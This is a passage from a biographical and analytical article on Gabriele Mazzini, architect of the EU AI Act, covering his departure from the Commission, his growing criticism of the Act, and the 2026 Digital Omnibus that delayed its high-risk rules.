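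He was cautious about treating the law as a model for other countries. He said he had written the first concept note with the EU's market and values in mind, not companies elsewhere. When a delegate from Mauritius asked what the Act meant for small developing states, Mazzini answered that copying it would in principle make no sense for a country with no AI systems to sell in Europe, although relations with the EU might give it other reasons.

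Near the end, Diplo's director, Jovan Kurbalija, told businesses not to panic because everyone was "equally confused". Mazzini objected that he had not said that. He conceded that there would be trouble if the rules applied the next day, which was why the law took effect in stages.

### His reservations in summer 2024

Mazzini spoke to IESE Insight on 21 June and 1 July 2024, within weeks of leaving. His clearest reservation was about small companies. He was "not sure we managed to find the proper balance" and thought the help for them had not been "bold enough". He would have considered exempting some companies from some of the rules until they reached a certain size. The final Act instead gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under official supervision and avoid fines if they follow the advice they receive.

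An exemption by size would have given job applicants less protection from small vendors' hiring tools, which can reject just as many qualified people as large vendors' tools. Mazzini did not discuss this in the interview.

He also pointed out that the rules put European firms at a disadvantage. They apply to everyone who sells in the EU, but a European start-up has to meet them in its home market from the beginning, while a foreign competitor can grow elsewhere first and enter the EU with the money to comply. He wondered whether the negotiators had paid enough attention to models in Europe's own languages, which he saw as an opportunity for local companies.

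He offered no solution for keeping the law up to date. The EU's constitutional rules require the legislature to decide the essential elements of a law, and the legislature moves more slowly than the technology. He expected this to remain "in some respects, an unsolved issue".

In these remarks, Mazzini did not call for the Act to be stopped or rewritten. He said in the same interview that being first gave the EU an advantage, because companies and governments elsewhere would have to take its law into account. He also described regulation as "a price you may have to pay" for some types of innovation. Commission officials have a duty of loyalty to the institution, so he may have held stronger views than he expressed.

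### Leaving the Commission

Mazzini told Spence that he left in July 2024, around the time the EU published the Act. In the same account, he said the negotiation process had been "not without its frustrations" and that the final version had "evolved significantly from the initial vision", but he did not say that this was why he left. He gave Aurora Live no reason in November 2024 either, saying only that he had since been travelling and had met growing interest in the law.

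One source, the notes to SHIFT's podcast episode *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024), recorded at the TEDAI conference in Vienna, describes his concerns about implementing the Act and its potential effect on European competitiveness, "and how that led him to quit his job". The producers wrote this summary after interviewing him, so it probably reflects something he told them. But the wording is theirs, and a one-sentence description may leave out other causes.

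His statements at the time fit that explanation. He had raised both concerns in office, and he became more openly critical almost immediately after leaving. In September 2024, the French member of the European Parliament Androuët (2024) cited a Bloomberg column of 1 August in *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*. In that column, Mazzini reportedly said that the regulatory bar may be too high.

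Other circumstances may have played a part. The legislative work he had led was finished and, according to Euroconf, he had held a fellowship at MIT since January 2024. His unit was also moving into the new AI Office. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that by mid-June the Commission had chosen Lucilla Sioli to head the office and Kilian Gross to run its regulatory unit. No source connects the fellowship or the reorganisation with his decision to leave. His concerns about the Act are therefore the best-supported reason, but no statement of his confirms it.

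## The MIT fellowship and his criticism of the Act, since 2024

Mazzini has two affiliations at MIT. He became a fellow of MIT Connection Science in January 2024, according to Euroconf, whose programme for that February still lists him as the Commission's team leader for the AI Act. He therefore held the fellowship for about six months before he left Brussels. Connection Science's website also lists him as a fellow. The OECD's speaker page and the notes to SHIFT's podcast list him as a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab.

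Neither title is a faculty post. MIT normally gives the unpaid title of research affiliate to outsiders who take part in its research. EY calls him a "research associate", probably by mistake, since that is a staff position at MIT. No source names any research he has done or course he has taught there. The biographies describe him as a speaker, lecturer and adviser on AI regulation, but they don't name his clients. Companies that dislike the Act might want an adviser who criticises it. But a complicated law also creates work for people who can explain it, so any commercial interest he has could bias him for or against the Act.

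It is unclear whether he still holds both titles in 2026. On his slides of August 2025, Mazzini calls himself "advisor, MIT affiliate".

### How his criticism hardened

His first known criticism after leaving was his remark, in Lionel Laurent's Bloomberg column of 1 August 2024, that the regulatory bar may be too high. Androuët, who sits with the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, quoted it in a written question to the Commission on 17 September. By her account, Mazzini feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms and benefit the American tech giants. She asked whether the Commission shared his "fears and regrets", though in the remark he expressed worry about the law's effects, not regret at having drafted it. It is unclear how the Commission answered.

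That November, he told Aurora Live that the Commission still had to clarify about 70 items through guidelines, templates and secondary legislation, which was "not ideal". He said companies might have to spend money on compliance that they would otherwise spend on AI engineers. But he advised them to propose their own interpretations of unclear rules, and he hoped other countries would adopt the Act's risk-based approach. He was blunter in *AI Act Architect*, an undated Trending Topics podcast from a TED AI conference in Vienna. Its title quotes him as saying that "what we have in place now is way more than enough".

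On 11 March 2025, Spence published the first part of an interview with Mazzini, who said that Parliament and the Council "kept adding" to the law instead of refining it. He also complained that some policymakers had "focused disproportionately on extreme, hypothetical risks".

He did not name the risks he meant, and later events are relevant to only some of them. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have intensified the European debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing and before a product goes on sale. The debate concerns incidents that have already happened and is far removed from the human extinction that Mazzini was sceptical about in 2024.

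In the second part, which Spence published on 1 April, Mazzini proposed remedies. He would start sector by sector, with a few clearly defined high-risk uses, and build up supervision gradually. He also wanted exemptions for companies below a certain turnover. He conceded that small companies can build harmful systems but thought, without explaining how, that a tiered law could take account of this "without sacrificing safety". He doubted that regulatory sandboxes would help much, because regulators might lack the staff and companies might not want to spend the time. But he told Spence that he still believed "in the value of regulating AI".

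In a talk in Zurich on 22 August 2025, Mazzini supported his complaint about the Act's complexity with figures. The Act fills 144 pages of the Official Journal, and he counted over 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission or under its oversight, not including the member states' own work. These included 24 powers to adopt secondary legislation, nine sets of guidelines, five templates and the codes of practice. By his count, the guidance already published came to about 250 pages, including 135 on the prohibited practices.

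Page counts are only a rough measure of burden. A company needs to read only the guidance on the rules that apply to it, and long guidelines with examples may leave less doubt than short ones. Some of the follow-up work comes from Mazzini's own design, which left the technical detail to standards bodies.

He made his strongest criticism three weeks later, on 12 September, in his interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a German-language paper. Silicon Continent quotes him in English. He wanted the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies", or change the law substantially. He now doubted "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and thought it would have been better to close specific legal gaps.

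The bans and the rules on general-purpose models already applied by then. Undoing them would have removed Parliament's additions, but also the ban on social scoring, which was in Mazzini's own draft.

His April and September statements are easier to reconcile if the September one is read with the emphasis on "technology". He had told Aurora Live that the drafters never wanted to regulate AI as a technology, only some of its uses, and his 2019 chapter had approached AI through existing laws. Even so, calling for the EU to stop the Act goes well beyond his advice in April. He does not explain the change in any source, but his August slides list competitiveness, European sovereignty and "geopolitical evolutions" among the challenges of regulating AI, which suggests that politics outside the Act had affected his thinking.

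### Whether the rush explains the problems

In the NZZ interview, Mazzini blamed much of the trouble on the alarm and haste that followed ChatGPT. Silicon Continent shares his low opinion of the law and accepts this explanation for the rules on general-purpose models, but points out that the high-risk categories predate ChatGPT. Its example is an American entrepreneur with a program that tailors lessons to each child. The entrepreneur said he would stay out of the European market because his product would soon be illegal there. The Act would actually class it as high-risk, so he could sell it if he met the requirements and left out any feature that reads pupils' emotions.

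The essay is right about the dates. Education was one of the eight areas in Annex III of the 2021 proposal, so Mazzini's own draft would have put similar requirements on the tutoring program. The essay is less convincing in claiming that the rush cannot explain the Act's complicated mix of authorities. The national authorities were already in the draft, but the AI Office and the scientific panel came in with the rules on general-purpose models.

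Erixon makes a similar objection in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, a commentary for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. He rejects what he takes to be Mazzini's implication that the Act's problems all lie in its rules on general-purpose models. He also finds serious problems in the Act's basic legal concepts and in its attempt to protect many kinds of rights through a law about one fast-changing technology.

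That is a fair reply to the NZZ interview but not to everything Mazzini has said. In March he had told Spence that the high-risk requirements might not be specific enough for so many different applications, and that small firms would struggle with them while there were no harmonised standards. He added that the drafters had chosen the requirements "in line with the latest thinking at the time". This comes close to admitting a fault in the draft, but he has generally blamed the changes Parliament and Council made more than the draft itself.

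Erixon also recalls Mazzini, as an official, trying to draw attention to how the Act would interact with other EU laws. He remembers Mazzini as thoughtful, but notes that the analysis behind the proposal barely covered the subject.

### The burden on companies

Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital policy, defended the Act on its behalf in January 2025, in answer to a different parliamentary question from Androuët's. She wrote that the main obligations apply to only a small number of high-risk systems, and that the providers of many of these can assess their own compliance. Small companies can also use sandboxes, training and a network of over 150 digital innovation hubs, which had already delivered more than 20,000 services.

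Her first point is correct, but it doesn't address Mazzini's complaint, which is about the companies the rules do cover. A small vendor of CV-screening software can assess its own tool, but without a harmonised standard it cannot be sure an authority will agree with the result. The number of services the hubs delivered doesn't show how many helped anyone comply with the Act.

Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act. He and Mazzini appeared on the same panel at Harvard in February 2024. On the podcast *Regulating AI*, which Mukherjee summarises, Benifei argued that people will not accept AI in healthcare or hiring unless they trust it, and questioned whether doctors should use untested systems to diagnose patients. He said that "not every innovation is good" and gave subliminal manipulation as an example. He denied that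 the law disadvantages European companies, arguing that foreign companies must meet the same requirements to sell in the EU.

Mazzini agrees with much of this. He gave EY the same reason for the law, that people will adopt a technology if they trust it not to harm them. In April 2025 he still called this "a compelling theory" that might prove true, but he questioned whether the obligations were proportionate. Neither man cites evidence that certification makes people more willing to use AI. On competition, Benifei is right that the rules are formally equal, but he doesn't address Mazzini's earlier point that European start-ups must comply from the beginning.

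It is hard to tell how much the Act has slowed AI development in Europe. Silicon Continent reports that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, Chinese companies 15 and the EU three. That gap opened before the rules on such models began to apply in August 2025, so the rules can explain it only if companies held back in anticipation. Mazzini acknowledged in March 2025 that other factors also affect Europe's ability to develop AI.

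*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study published in October 2025, provides better evidence on the burden. It found that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, for instance where the Act meets the rules on medical devices, and that the Act itself was not the main obstacle. This supports what Mazzini had said in office about the "tsunami" of digital laws, but it weakens the case for stopping only one of them. Erixon likewise suspects that changing the AI Act alone would have little economic effect, and he wants the EU to review the GDPR, the Data Act and other digital laws along with it.

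### The emotion-recognition ban

Mazzini's most specific objection is to the Act's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. The ban, which the Parliament introduced, has applied since February 2025 and exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. In March 2025 he told Spence that concerns about privacy and accuracy were valid, but that the ban was too rigid. He said such systems could help keep students engaged, adapt lessons to them and support their mental health. He also thought the ban unnecessary because the GDPR already regulates profiling.

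The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is scientific. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person does so differently at different times, so the systems are unreliable. The second is the imbalance of power. An employee or a pupil can seldom refuse to be watched, and a wrong reading could lead to a missed promotion or an unfair mark.

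The GDPR only partly covers these concerns. It requires a legal basis for collecting the data and limits fully automated decisions, but it does not keep an unreliable product off the market. An employer could also avoid the limits on automated decisions by having a manager make the final choice after seeing an emotion score. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, likewise argues that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough.

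The ban is also narrower than Mazzini's description suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, it covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a tutoring program may still respond to a pupil's wrong answers. He is right that it rules out some potentially useful products before anyone has tested them properly. But since the accuracy of these systems is in doubt and the people they monitor have little choice about it, the ban seems better justified than he allows.

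In April he made a similar objection to the ban on using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics or sexual preferences. He said the rule applied whatever the purpose, even though a developer might need to detect race to check a system for racial bias. This overstates the ban, which does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Elsewhere, the Act also lets developers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

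### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the old and new dates:

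| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

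The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were not ready. The vendor of CV-screening software therefore has 16 more months, but will then have to meet broadly the same requirements.

The Omnibus meets only some of Mazzini's demands. It postpones the high-risk rules but leaves the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models in force. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), stresses that the law keeps its main provisions and its risk-based approach. The ban on emotion recognition stays, and a new ban applies from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

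The legislators extended the lighter paperwork for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, and gave all these firms priority in a new EU-level sandbox. They did not adopt the turnover-based exemption he wanted for small companies.

The Omnibus comes closest to his ideas on overlap with other laws. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission will instead write AI requirements into the separate law on machines. For medical devices, toys, lifts and boats, it can limit the AI Act where the sector's own law has similar requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). This is a step towards regulating sector by sector. But each of these changes gives the Commission more secondary legislation or guidance to write, adding to the list of tasks he complained about.

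Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in healthcare may be useless in policing. Too few bodies are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. Only a handful of leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model has passed the threshold of 10^25 operations. She doubts that a later deadline will solve any of these problems. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) had warned of the same outcome before the proposal came out, and called for ways to adjust the law as its effects become known.

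Others think the Omnibus weakened the Act too much. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to put safeguards for such machines into the machinery law. Ståhl and Romani argue that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards voluntarily until then, but that standards cannot give workers protection that the law does not guarantee. Mazzini's approach could cause the same problem in other sectors if the EU took a product out of the general law before the sector's own rules were ready.

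There is no evidence that Mazzini brought about the Omnibus, and he is not known to have commented on it publicly. In July 2025, two months before his interview with the NZZ, the heads of 40 European technology companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, according to PYMNTS. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, joined the calls four days after the interview, as Nugent (2025) reported in *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. A week later Virkkunen still opposed a delay, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, although the Commission was already considering one. The Council traces the simplification programme to reports by Draghi and another former Italian prime minister, Enrico Letta, and to a request from EU leaders in October 2024.
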